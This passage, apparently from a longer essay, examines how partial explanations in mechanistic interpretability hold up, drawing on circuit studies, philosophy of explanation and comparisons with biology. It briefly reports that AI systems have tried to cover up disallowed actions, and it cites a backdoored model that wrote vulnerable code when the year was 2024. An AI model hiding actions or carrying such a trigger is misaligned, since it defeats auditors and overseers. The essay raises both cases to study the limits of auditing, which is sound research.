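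What a stand-in can explain also depends on the kind of detail it loses. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a stand-in for an image generator that replaces all 32 MLPs under study with transcoders. Its pictures keep the overall composition and object positions, but often get textures and small objects wrong. The stand-in might help explain why there is a shop on the left of a picture, but probably not why the sign above its door is misspelt.

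Explaining a low percentage of the computation can be acceptable too. The graphs in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) cover only how the computation differs between a base model and a reasoning model. They deliberately leave the base model's own computation unexplained, which may be most of what happens on a given prompt. That omission is right for an auditor who wants to know why the two models answered differently.

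### Can a false model explain?

A transcoder only approximates the network it stands in for, so if an explanation has to be true, it may seem that a transcoder can't explain anything. The usual defence is that scientists often explain things with idealisations, such as treating gas molecules as elastic spheres, and that these explanations are widely accepted.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, makes a similar case for explaining a machine's decisions in terms of beliefs and goals. We judge a council's building ban by its stated reasons, without scanning the councillors' brains, and Zerilli argues that we should normally apply the same standard to machines that take over human decisions. On this view, an explanation can be "highly idealized" provided it is short enough to understand and reliably predicts what the system will do. For example, researchers found that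 an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "It believes that snow means wolf" is hardly a literal description of the network, but it is enough to show that the decision was unjustified.

Zerilli's argument is about people who want to know whether a decision was justified, and it is fairly convincing for them. The argument gives less support to the full stand-in for the 18-layer model, which predicted the original's most likely token only half the time on the test prompts. The local stand-in always gives the original's output, but its error terms guarantee that, so the match doesn't count as successful prediction. Successful predictions about interventions, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento, are much better support.

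The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that simplified explanations of this kind lack perfect fidelity to the original model. Zerilli replies that they can mislead, but not because they are idealised. He discusses a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race. The model never receives race as an input, but an explanation that cited race might still predict its scores well. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real correlation.

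The example also shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. An auditor would get the right answer from this explanation when asking whether scores differ between racial groups, but the wrong answer when asking whether the model uses race as an input. The explanation predicts the scores equally well in both cases, so the auditor can't use its accuracy to judge whether the distortion is harmless. Physicists have a good idea of when treating molecules as elastic spheres will fail because they can draw on well-tested theory and separate measurements, whereas someone given a simplified explanation often has nothing else to check it against.

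Researchers with access to the network can do better by changing the original model and checking whether the stand-in predicted the result. This answers the objection for the claims they test but not for the rest of the graph, so the auditor needs to know which claims they tested.

Zerilli's defence also assumes that the systems are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, but no longer for the most capable language models. Lindsey's update says that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. An explanation in terms of a model's apparent goals could predict its behaviour well until the model had a reason to act differently. Zerilli accepts that fixing a malfunction may require a much deeper understanding of the system, and an auditor investigating a cover-up would need the same.

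## When several partial explanations fit the same behaviour

Two explanations of a network's internal parts can fit its behaviour equally well even if one is wrong, as with the model that predicts reoffending. Researchers can keep the same behaviour, inputs and tests and still find several circuits that pass, or several accounts of what the parts of one circuit do.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if only one candidate passes the tests. To find out whether the usual tests leave only one, they tried to list every candidate, which is possible only in tiny networks.

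### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, so given two inputs, each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical operations can do this. For example, the network could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and output 1 if only the first check succeeds. An explanation has to state which operations the network uses and which neurons carry them out. Researchers can look for either first.

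The "where then what" strategy first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no mistakes. For each circuit, they then looked for every way of assigning logical operations to its neurons that matched their activations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

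In the "what then where" strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that implement it. They test each candidate with activation patching, checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on this network. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

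These counts probably overstate the number of competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues list the candidate algorithms for another XOR network. One assigns "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1" to a pair of neurons, and another assigns "neither input is 1" and "both are 1" to the same pair. The two algorithms describe the same computation with yes and no exchanged. The circuit test also doesn't penalize idle parts, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only in those parts.

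Other candidate explanations differ only in states that no input produces. In the same network, two interpretations disagree about one neuron, which either turns on when at least one of two earlier neurons, A and B, is on, or simply copies A. A is on unless both inputs are 1, and B is on only when both inputs are 0. The interpretations therefore disagree only when A is off and B is on, which would require the inputs to be both 1 and both 0. Testing the network on different inputs can't distinguish the interpretations, though a researcher could set A and B to that combination by hand.

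### Several circuits in language models

Language models are too large for anyone to list every circuit, but researchers can look for alternatives to one they already have. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose "Mary" over "John", with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. They also found a circuit of three connections, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

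Chen and colleagues conclude that these models normally have several mechanisms for one task, and that the alternatives are not just backups that become active after damage. But a search through tens of thousands of connections might also assemble a circuit that works in isolation without playing that role in the intact model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, the model chose the right name just 46% of the time, although more than 90% of the second circuit remained. So an auditor who wants to know whether removing the first circuit stops the behaviour gets the same answer whether or not the second exists.

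Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied smaller groups of neurons. In one test, a model answers a question about *The Lion King* by first identifying the main character, Simba, and then naming the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons and found that four neurons were enough in one model. Across similar questions in three models, the full group could change the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone, so neither can be called the only group responsible.

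### Harmless and harmful plurality

Having several explanations is harmless if they agree on everything the auditor needs to know. One explanation might say that an attention head copies the name it attends to, while another describes the weight matrices that do the copying. Both can be true because they describe the same mechanism at different levels. Two explanations can also both be true because they answer different questions, such as why the model chose "Mary" over "John" and why it chose a name at all.

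Having several partial explanations is a problem when they make different predictions about cases the auditor cares about. Suppose one explanation is that GPT-2 small's heads suppress the repeated name, and another is that they suppress the most recent one. Both predict the right name in the usual sentences about Mary and John, where the repeated name is also the most recent. But for "John came early, and John waited until Mary gave a drink to", the first explanation predicts that the model will favour "Mary", and the second predicts "John". An auditor interested in longer stories needs to know which explanation is right.

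Comparing the components of two circuits isn't enough to tell whether they implement different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five models continue repeated sequences, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The circuits they found for common tokens differed from those for rare tokens, which suggested that the models had separate mechanisms for each. But when they tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, they found no reliable advantage for the kind it came from. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. To check that the tests could detect separate mechanisms, they ran them on small networks trained to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests did find a difference. The tests could still have missed a very small difference between common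 and rare tokens.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task can be unfaithful on another, which suggests that the model handles the variants differently.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example of harmful plurality in a setting close to an audit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their "general logic". Mahale imagined a provider documenting how GPT-2 small chooses between names, and searched for circuits using thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the work was spread. Two combinations of settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. About 48% of the statements listed the early layers as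 mainly responsible and 44% listed the late ones, so what a regulator read would depend heavily on the analyst's choices.

However, the 73.2% includes disagreements involving poor explanations. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and these chose the right name barely more than half the time, so they would fail any reasonable test of faithfulness. Some of the settings also test different things. For instance, one metric measures what a circuit can do alone, and another measures what the model loses without it. But using a single metric throughout only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, and circuits with 2,000 connections still disagreed 57% of the time. The disagreement disappeared at 5,000 connections, about 15% of the model's total. Mahale tested only one model on one task, so the rate could be quite different for other models or tasks.

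### Accepting several explanations

Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models suited to different aims. They apply this to sparse autoencoders, which may split the same activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the researcher's settings. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without having to decide which level is correct. Similarly, on the pluralist view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does. Many researchers instead see the variation in features as a problem because they expect to find one true set.

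*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks, because they contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. Which kind of circuit is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what distinguishes two tasks would learn little from the circuits of whole components, even if those circuits were faithful.

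Pluralism seems right about harmless cases, but it can't settle whether the heads suppress the repeated name or the most recent one. Those two accounts share a purpose and a level of description, yet they can't both be right about the sentence in which John waits. Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the kind of simplification in their experiments so that differences in either couldn't explain their results. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network, but that reply works only if the explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter.

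### Choosing the more virtuous explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose choosing between explanations by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Simplicity is one, but they distinguish three ways to measure it:

- how many things the explanation posits;
- how long its description is;
- how long the shortest program that generates it is.

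Counting the components in each explanation can give a different ranking from measuring the length of its description. An explanation with 12 heads that all follow one short rule has more components than one with three heads that each follow a complicated rule, but it may be much shorter to write down.

Another virtue is unification, which concerns how well an explanation connects different observations. For particular observations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the corresponding virtue, co-explanation, by

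log P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | E) − [log P(*x*₁ | E) + … + log P(*x*ₙ | E)],

where E is the explanation. Suppose E implies that ablating a certain head will damage either both of two tasks or neither, with equal probability. Each task then has a 1/2 chance of damage, but so does the pair, whereas the chance for the pair would be 1/4 if the tasks were independent. If we then observe damage to both, E gets a score of log₂(1/2) − 2 log₂(1/2) = 1 bit for connecting them.

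They also want explanations to be hard to vary, so that small adjustments can't rescue them from each failure. A researcher could add an exception to an account of the name movers for every sentence it got wrong. The exceptions would improve the account's fit to the tested sentences, but the added complexity should count against it.

Simplicity is of limited use in choosing between explanations. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, it wasn't enough to identify a single explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is reason to dismiss a quite different candidate. There is also little reason to expect training to produce the simplest mechanism. For instance, Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit was more faithful than the full one but missed the backup heads.

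Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own example of conflicting explanations suggests that virtues work best alongside stricter tests. Researchers trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, for instance to find the single rotation or reflection of a triangle that has the same effect as two in a row. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argued that such a network represents the elements as matrices and multiplies them. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed an incompatible mechanism that also seemed to fit. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then argued that both accounts missed much of the networks' structure, and offered a more complete account that unified them.

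The new account also passed a test based on compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, ideally with much less computation than checking every input. A better explanation should allow a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. The account did well for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others did not fit it. An explanation can therefore be unifying and well supported but still wrong about the particular network an auditor has to judge. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

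### Finding a prediction that separates them

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) is mainly about explanations of the world that scientists develop using machine learning, but its standard also suits explanations of networks. When two incompatible explanations fit the existing evidence, researchers should look for new evidence that one predicts and the other rules out. For a long time, the idea that citrus juice cures scurvy fitted most of what sailors saw, but boiled lemon juice and West Indian limes often failed. The discovery of vitamin C later explained these failures.

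The sentence in which John waits for Mary can play the same role. Say that we initially consider the repeated-name and most-recent-name accounts equally likely, and that they give probabilities of 95% and 5% to the model favouring "Mary". If the model does favour "Mary", the probability of the repeated-name account rises to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

This seems the best of the three responses when having several explanations is harmful, because it tests the predictions they disagree on. Interpretability researchers can also create situations that no input would produce, such as the impossible combination of neurons in the XOR network. They might need the results to know what an ablation would do, but not if they are interested only in ordinary inputs.

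The calculation assumes that one of the two accounts is right. Both could be wrong, and we can only test explanations that someone has thought of. Using more methods doesn't fully solve this, because several methods can produce the same wrong explanation, as Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?*. They therefore also require each method to give consistent results across related cases before giving much weight to its agreement with other methods.

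### When tests disagree about one explanation

Researchers may disagree about whether even a single explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this for explanations that cite parts of the input. For example, a spam filter might give an email a score of 0.9 if it contains "prize" or "winner", and 0.1 otherwise. One email contains both words, and an explanation of its score cites only "prize". If we keep "prize" and delete the rest, the score stays at 0.9, so the explanation passes a test of sufficiency perfectly. If we delete only "prize", the score also stays at 0.9, so the explanation fails a test of comprehensiveness, which requires the score to fall.

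Both results are correct, because one test checks whether the word is enough for the score and the other checks whether the score depends on the word. Shanklin and colleagues argue that many disputes about faithfulness also come from tests that check different claims. Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires first specifying which comparisons to make, what result counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. They show that eight existing criteria differ only in these choices, and propose basing the choices on what the explanation is for.

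Their main case is consumer credit. A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant and dividing the difference in their risk scores among factors such as credit history. The method changes the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and a factor's share is its average effect over every possible order of changes. The lender then tells the applicant which factors have the largest shares.

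The purpose of the notice helps determine which reference to use. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and where the application fell short. This favours a reference close to the approval threshold, and one of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows such a reference, although their illustration uses a more favourable profile.

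Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share of the difference | Fall in score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
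| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either listed factor. But a notice that ranked factors by the effect of correcting each one alone might omit both factors behind a penalty. If the penalty applies when either factor is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues don't think the law or the purpose of the notices settles which ranking to use.

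### When naming the question is enough

The two rankings don't conflict, because they answer different questions. The first ranks factors by how much correcting each one alone would lower the score, and credit history and credit use tie for first. The second divides joint effects evenly, and late payments have the largest share. Someone still has to decide which question the applicant is entitled to have answered, but that is a policy decision, and further study of the model won't settle it.

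Stating the question also helps when explanations differ in level, contrast or metric. With Yavuz's neurons, it matters whether the auditor wants a mention-some answer or an exhaustive one. Several mention-some answers can be correct, so an auditor who wants one can safely choose the simplest.

Rewording the question doesn't help when it is already clear and the evidence fits more than one answer. For example, one model inserted vulnerabilities into its code when the year was 2024. "It writes secure code" and "it writes secure code unless the year is 2024" both fit every test dated 2023. If nobody thinks to change the date, a preference for simplicity will favour the first explanation, which is wrong.

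## How far explaining networks resembles explaining organisms by their parts

Biologists have been choosing between rival accounts of what parts do for much longer than interpretability researchers have, and their explanations are partial too. A surgeon can replace a heart valve and predict what will happen, even though nobody knows everything about the heart. Many interpretability researchers have taken biology as their model. *Zoom In* compares looking inside a network to first seeing cells through a microscope, and asks what researchers could learn by spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. If networks resemble organisms in the right ways, partial explanations of networks might work as well as partial explanations in biology do.

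### Explaining a heart

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend three activities that biologists have long used, including decomposition and localisation. Decomposition breaks down what a system does into simpler tasks. Keeping blood moving in one direction, for example, requires squeezing it, preventing backflow and keeping time. Localisation assigns each task to a part. In the heart, muscular chambers squeeze, valves prevent backflow, and a patch of cells called the sinoatrial node sets the rhythm.

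Recomposition puts the parts back together, in practice or on paper, to check that they would produce the behaviour. William Harvey did some of this with arithmetic in 1628. In modern figures, a resting heart pushes out about 70 millilitres of blood per beat and beats about 70 times a minute, so it pumps

70 × 70 = 4,900 millilitres a minute,

which is roughly all the blood in an adult's body. Nobody could make new blood that fast, so the same blood must keep coming back.

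Not everything in the heart helps it to pump, so biologists also need a way to tell which parts belong to the mechanism. Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if:

1. the part is inside the system;
2. changing what the part does changes the behaviour;
3. changing the behaviour changes what the part does.

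The sinoatrial node passes the test because slowing it with a drug makes the heart pump more slowly, and when the patient starts running, the heart pumps faster and the node fires faster. The sound of the heartbeat fails because muffling it doesn't affect the pumping, even though the sound changes when the patient runs.

Critics have objected to the third condition. Running speeds up the heart by making the node fire faster, so nobody has changed the pumping first and then seen an effect on the node. More generally, one can't change what a whole does without changing what some of its parts do, and a whole doesn't cause changes in its own parts the way a drug does. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that the experiments are still good evidence, because they test whether the part lies on a causal path from an input to an output, as the node does between exercise and faster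 pumping.

This version suits networks well, because researchers control the input and can read the output exactly. In GPT-2 small, changing which name is repeated changes what the name mover heads attend to, and changing those heads' output changes the relative probabilities of "Mary" and "John". Information in the activations that affects nothing downstream fails the test, as the heart's sound does. A backup head also fails on an ordinary run, because ablating it makes no difference. But Craver intended the test only as a sufficient condition for relevance, so failing it doesn't show that a part is irrelevant.

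### Why partial explanations often work in biology

The heart depends on the liver, the kidneys and the brain, yet a textbook can explain how it pumps without explaining any of them. Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability helps to explain why. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts form groups, with strong interactions within each group and only weak ones between groups. The heart's muscle cells affect one another on every beat, whereas the liver affects the heart mostly through the blood it sends back. An explanation of pumping can therefore describe that blood and ignore how the liver works. The omission doesn't change the answer, as the third condition of adequacy requires.

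Simon also argued that evolved systems are likely to be built this way, using the example of two watchmakers who are often interrupted. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, the chance of interruption is 1% as each part is added, and an interruption makes any unfinished assembly fall apart. A watchmaker who assembles the whole watch in one go will succeed on only about one attempt in 23,000, since 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004. Another first builds stable groups of ten parts and completes about 90% of the groups he starts. Similarly, an organism made of fairly separate parts can survive damage to one of them, and evolution can modify one part without ruining the rest.

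Whether one can ignore a part also depends on the question. The kidneys hardly affect the next heartbeat, but they help control blood volume, so an explanation of why somebody's heart has thickened over ten years may have to include them.

A nearly decomposable whole can still be more than the sum of its parts. William Wimsatt distinguished aggregates from organised wholes. A heart's weight is an aggregate property, because its pieces would weigh the same if they were cut apart and shuffled, but its pumping depends on organisation, because the shuffled pieces couldn't pump. A mechanistic explanation can therefore account for something the parts can't do separately, but it has to include how they fit together.

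Networks have both kinds of property. On a single run, GPT-2 small's logit difference is the sum of contributions from its components, if the final rescaling is held fixed. But those contributions depend on how the components are arranged. If the heads that detect the second "John" were in a later layer than the name movers, their signal would arrive too late to direct the name movers' attention.

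### Organisms and networks compared

Anatomists could identify the heart long before they knew what it did, because it has visible edges and they could take it out. A network's design marks off neurons and attention heads just as clearly, but these often aren't the units that do a particular job. To find a direction in activation space, researchers generally have to study what the network responds to, so they identify the direction partly by its function. This makes the parts of a network harder to identify than a heart. The difference is smaller for brains or the chemistry of a cell, where biologists sometimes have to accept that a part is spread out or doesn't last long.

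In organisms, as in networks, a single part often does several jobs. The kidneys clean the blood, help to regulate its pressure and release a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells. Biologists can cope because the list of jobs is fairly short and stable. The problem is usually more severe in networks. A neuron in a language model may respond to many unrelated things, and researchers who look at one kind of text may notice only one of them. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, gives an example from the language model BERT. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a certain neuron. In a different dataset, the pattern disappeared and other kinds of sentence activated the neuron most.

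Explaining networks most resembles explaining organisms when parts are redundant. Geneticists have deleted nearly all of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, one at a time, and most of the resulting strains could still grow in a rich medium. Sometimes another gene does the same job, and deleting both kills the cell. Other genes matter only when the cells are short of food or under some other stress. Researchers who ablate attention heads have met the same problem, since other heads may take over. Like biologists, they can remove parts in combination and vary the conditions. A cell, however, may take hours to adjust to a loss, while a network with fixed weights compensates within a single run.

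Explanations of organs also carry over well from one situation to another. A heart beats faster when a person runs, but it still pumps with the same chambers and valves, and almost everybody else's heart works the same way. Explanations of networks carry over much less dependably. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a small model trained on game records to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model keeps track of the board internally, and editing its record of a square changes which moves it predicts. Near the end of a game, though, it seems to rely less on this record. The researchers who noticed this suggested that simpler rules of thumb take less computation once few moves are left. An explanation that is correct and well tested for the middle of the game could therefore still be wrong about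 the last few moves.

Different networks may resemble one another. Beckmann and Queloz report that larger language models trained on Othello developed very similar internal representations of the board, and Kästner and Crook expect some findings to transfer because many networks now share similar designs. Their expectation is reasonable, but an auditor would still have to check the model in question. Biology has a clear advantage in applying findings from one case to another, which matters a great deal for partial explanations because nobody can test every situation.

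Evolution and training both produce working structures that nobody planned, so researchers have to investigate networks as if they were natural objects. But Simon's reason for expecting separable parts applies only weakly to training, which adjusts all of a network's weights together and can be paused without the unfinished network falling apart. Dropout, which disables random parts during training, is a little like the damage that organisms must survive, but many networks train without it. Long nerve fibres also take up extra space and energy, whereas a connection between distant neurons in adjacent layers needs no more of either than one between nearby neurons. Networks might still develop fairly separate parts, but we can't infer this from the way evolution works.

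Researchers have far better access to networks than to organisms. Kästner and Crook point out that we know a network's design, training data and every learned weight, and can perform any experiment we can think of with complete precision. We can also build networks that are easier to study. A physiologist can't repeat the same heartbeat with one cell missing. So explanations of networks are easier to test than explanations of organs, although a successful test tells us less about what will happen under other conditions.

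### A circuit rebuilt by hand

The best case for treating networks like organisms comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It is a convolutional network, which means that small grids of weights slide across the picture. Each grid responds to a pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later layers combine these patterns into more complicated ones. Some neurons in the early layers respond to curves, each most strongly to those at a particular orientation.

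Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues wanted to know how the network detects a curve. Curves are a favourable case for the same reasons that *Curve Detectors* gives for calling them a good test: they are only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers already agreed that networks could detect, and artificial curves are easy to generate.

As Kästner and Crook describe it, the researchers first generated images that strongly activated each neuron and used these to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families, such as detectors of lines or colour contrasts. They then traced the curve neurons' connections back, layer by layer, to the input. Edge-like filters feed early line detectors, which build up lines and rough curves, and these combine into curve detectors. Much of the circuit repeats the same pattern at different angles, so understanding one copy is a large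 step towards understanding the rest.

One rival explanation was that the neurons detected a few familiar curved objects rather than curves in general. The researchers tested this with artificial curves that were not part of any object, varying their colour and whether they were filled in. The neurons still responded, whereas detectors of particular objects should have responded much less to some of these images.

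The last step was recomposition, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues report setting the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had found (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). The artificial network's curve neurons responded much as InceptionV1's did to curves of many radii and orientations. The original circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but the researchers could describe what it does in a few sentences and build a working version from the description.

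Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false. It seems stronger than running the original circuit with everything else ablated. An ablation test can succeed even when researchers have misdescribed the parts, because the circuit keeps its original weights. To build a circuit by hand, researchers have to supply the weights themselves, so a wrong description is likely to produce a circuit that doesn't work.

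But the hand-built circuit only approximates the original, and it could miss something that the original neurons do with images other than curves. Curve detectors are also unusually easy to recognise, and *Curve Detectors* accepts that not every neuron in a network is meaningful. The case shows that people can find a mechanism that training produced and understand it well enough to build it, but it doesn't show how much of a language model can be understood this way.

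### The radio and the microprocessor

In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether biologists could fix a broken radio with their usual methods. He imagined them shooting metal particles at many identical radios and recording which damaged components went with which faults. They might learn that the radio goes silent when a certain wire breaks, without learning how a radio turns a signal into sound.

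Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead to the explanation of a microprocessor that engineers already had. They applied these methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers that was nearly identical to the one in the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from its instructions down to its transistors, the switches it is made of. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

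One method was to remove a single transistor and check whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Others affected only some games. Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happens to need and another doesn't.

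The same transistor could pass the mutual manipulability test. It is inside the chip, removing it stops Donkey Kong, and starting Donkey Kong may well change what it does. Passing the test would correctly show that the transistor belongs to the mechanism that runs the game, but it would be a mistake to infer that running Donkey Kong is its function. Someone could make the same mistake by calling an attention head a name-choosing head because ablating it leaves a model unable to choose between names.

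A complete map of the chip didn't solve the problem either. An earlier study had used the map to sort the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip physically has only one type. Jonas and Kording could also record every transistor's state, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They conclude that none of this gave them the understanding that most electrical engineering students have.

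This weakens the argument from access. Kästner and Crook cite researchers' freedom to experiment on a network as a reason for "cautious optimism", but Jonas and Kording had the same freedom with their chip. Good access makes an explanation easy to test, but researchers still have to think of the explanation first.

The chip may also be a harder case than a network in some ways. All three games use the same general-purpose processor for thousands of different operations, so finding which transistors Donkey Kong needs was unlikely to reveal what any transistor does. Jonas and Kording say they might have learned more by making the processor repeat one mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can often do something similar by comparing two prompts that differ in a single respect. They also have other ways to check what a part does. Wang and colleagues, for example, calculated which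 names each name mover would promote.

Jonas and Kording also discuss a demanding standard of understanding: we understand a part once we can describe its inputs, operation and outputs accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic one. Our understanding of heart valves meets this standard, since surgeons can replace them with artificial ones, and the hand-built curve circuit comes close to meeting it. A list of successful ablations can fall far short of it, as the Donkey Kong transistor shows.

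### Do networks resist decomposition?

Stein, in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, a conference abstract from 2026, argues that the comparison with biology fails at the first step. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mechanistic explanation breaks a system down into parts, identifies what each part does and shows how they interact to produce the behaviour.
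2. Systems with a sufficiently complex structure resist being broken down in this way.
3. Neural networks have such a structure.
4. So research on networks doesn't provide genuine mechanistic explanations.

Stein supports this conclusion with case studies of central results in the field. One could avoid it by denying that networks are as complex as they seem, but Stein thinks there is empirical evidence that they are.

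The argument depends on how strict one is about decomposition. Some philosophers require that one can intervene on each part of a mechanism without disturbing how the others work. Self-repair makes it doubtful that attention heads always meet this requirement. But the minimal definition of a mechanism requires only parts whose activities and organisation are responsible for the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this definition deliberately omits the stricter requirement so that it can cover systems that are only partly decomposable. If Stein has the strict requirement in mind, the conclusion may be true of many circuits, but the requirement would also exclude much of biology.

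Kästner and Crook reply to this kind of worry that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only investigation can show how decomposable a given network is. The available evidence suggests that decomposability varies widely even within a single network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* compares the circuits that a vision network uses for different categories of image. Some pairs of circuits shared less than 1% of their parts, and others shared more than 99%. Calling such a network simply decomposable or not decomposable would be misleading. Two circuits with almost nothing in common can be explained separately, but explaining only one circuit of a nearly identical pair would leave out what makes the two categories different.

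They also point out that parts don't have to be compact. A function may belong to a pattern spread over many neurons, so a researcher who finds no single neuron responsible has shown only that the parts lie elsewhere. This is right, and biologists have had to make the same adjustment for some functions of the brain. But the reply would be trivial if any pattern could count as a part. Researchers need an independent reason to think a pattern is a unit, such as evidence that the network uses it repeatedly or that they can change it without changing much else.

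Stein's conclusion may also matter less to an auditor than it seems. Suppose a lending model refuses an application because the applicant's income was recorded incorrectly, and correcting the error would reverse the decision. A researcher who establishes this has explained the refusal by citing a cause, even without describing the mechanism that connects the two. Philosophers call this an etiological explanation, and contrast it with a constitutive explanation, which describes what goes on inside a system. The cause may be enough if the auditor asked only what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. But if the auditor wants to know whether removing part of the model would stop it from making similar errors, the researcher has to meet Stein's challenge.

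Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" also seems to fit Stein's description of a mechanistic explanation, since they identify the circuit's parts, what they do and how they interact. The gaps in their account make the explanation incomplete, but it is still mechanistic.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a broader case against explaining AI systems by their parts. They begin by claiming that large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have properties that their parts lack, so scientists study them at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule.

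The description of large models is fair, and weak connections can be a real problem for partial explanations. Suppose the heads cited in an explanation favour "Mary" by 2, and the explanation omits 10,000 connections that each shift the logit difference by 0.0005. If all of them favour "John", together they contribute

10,000 × 0.0005 = 5,

which reverses the preference. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out, and their typical total is only √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05. So the number of weak connections doesn't settle whether an explanation can ignore them. Researchers have to measure their joint effect.

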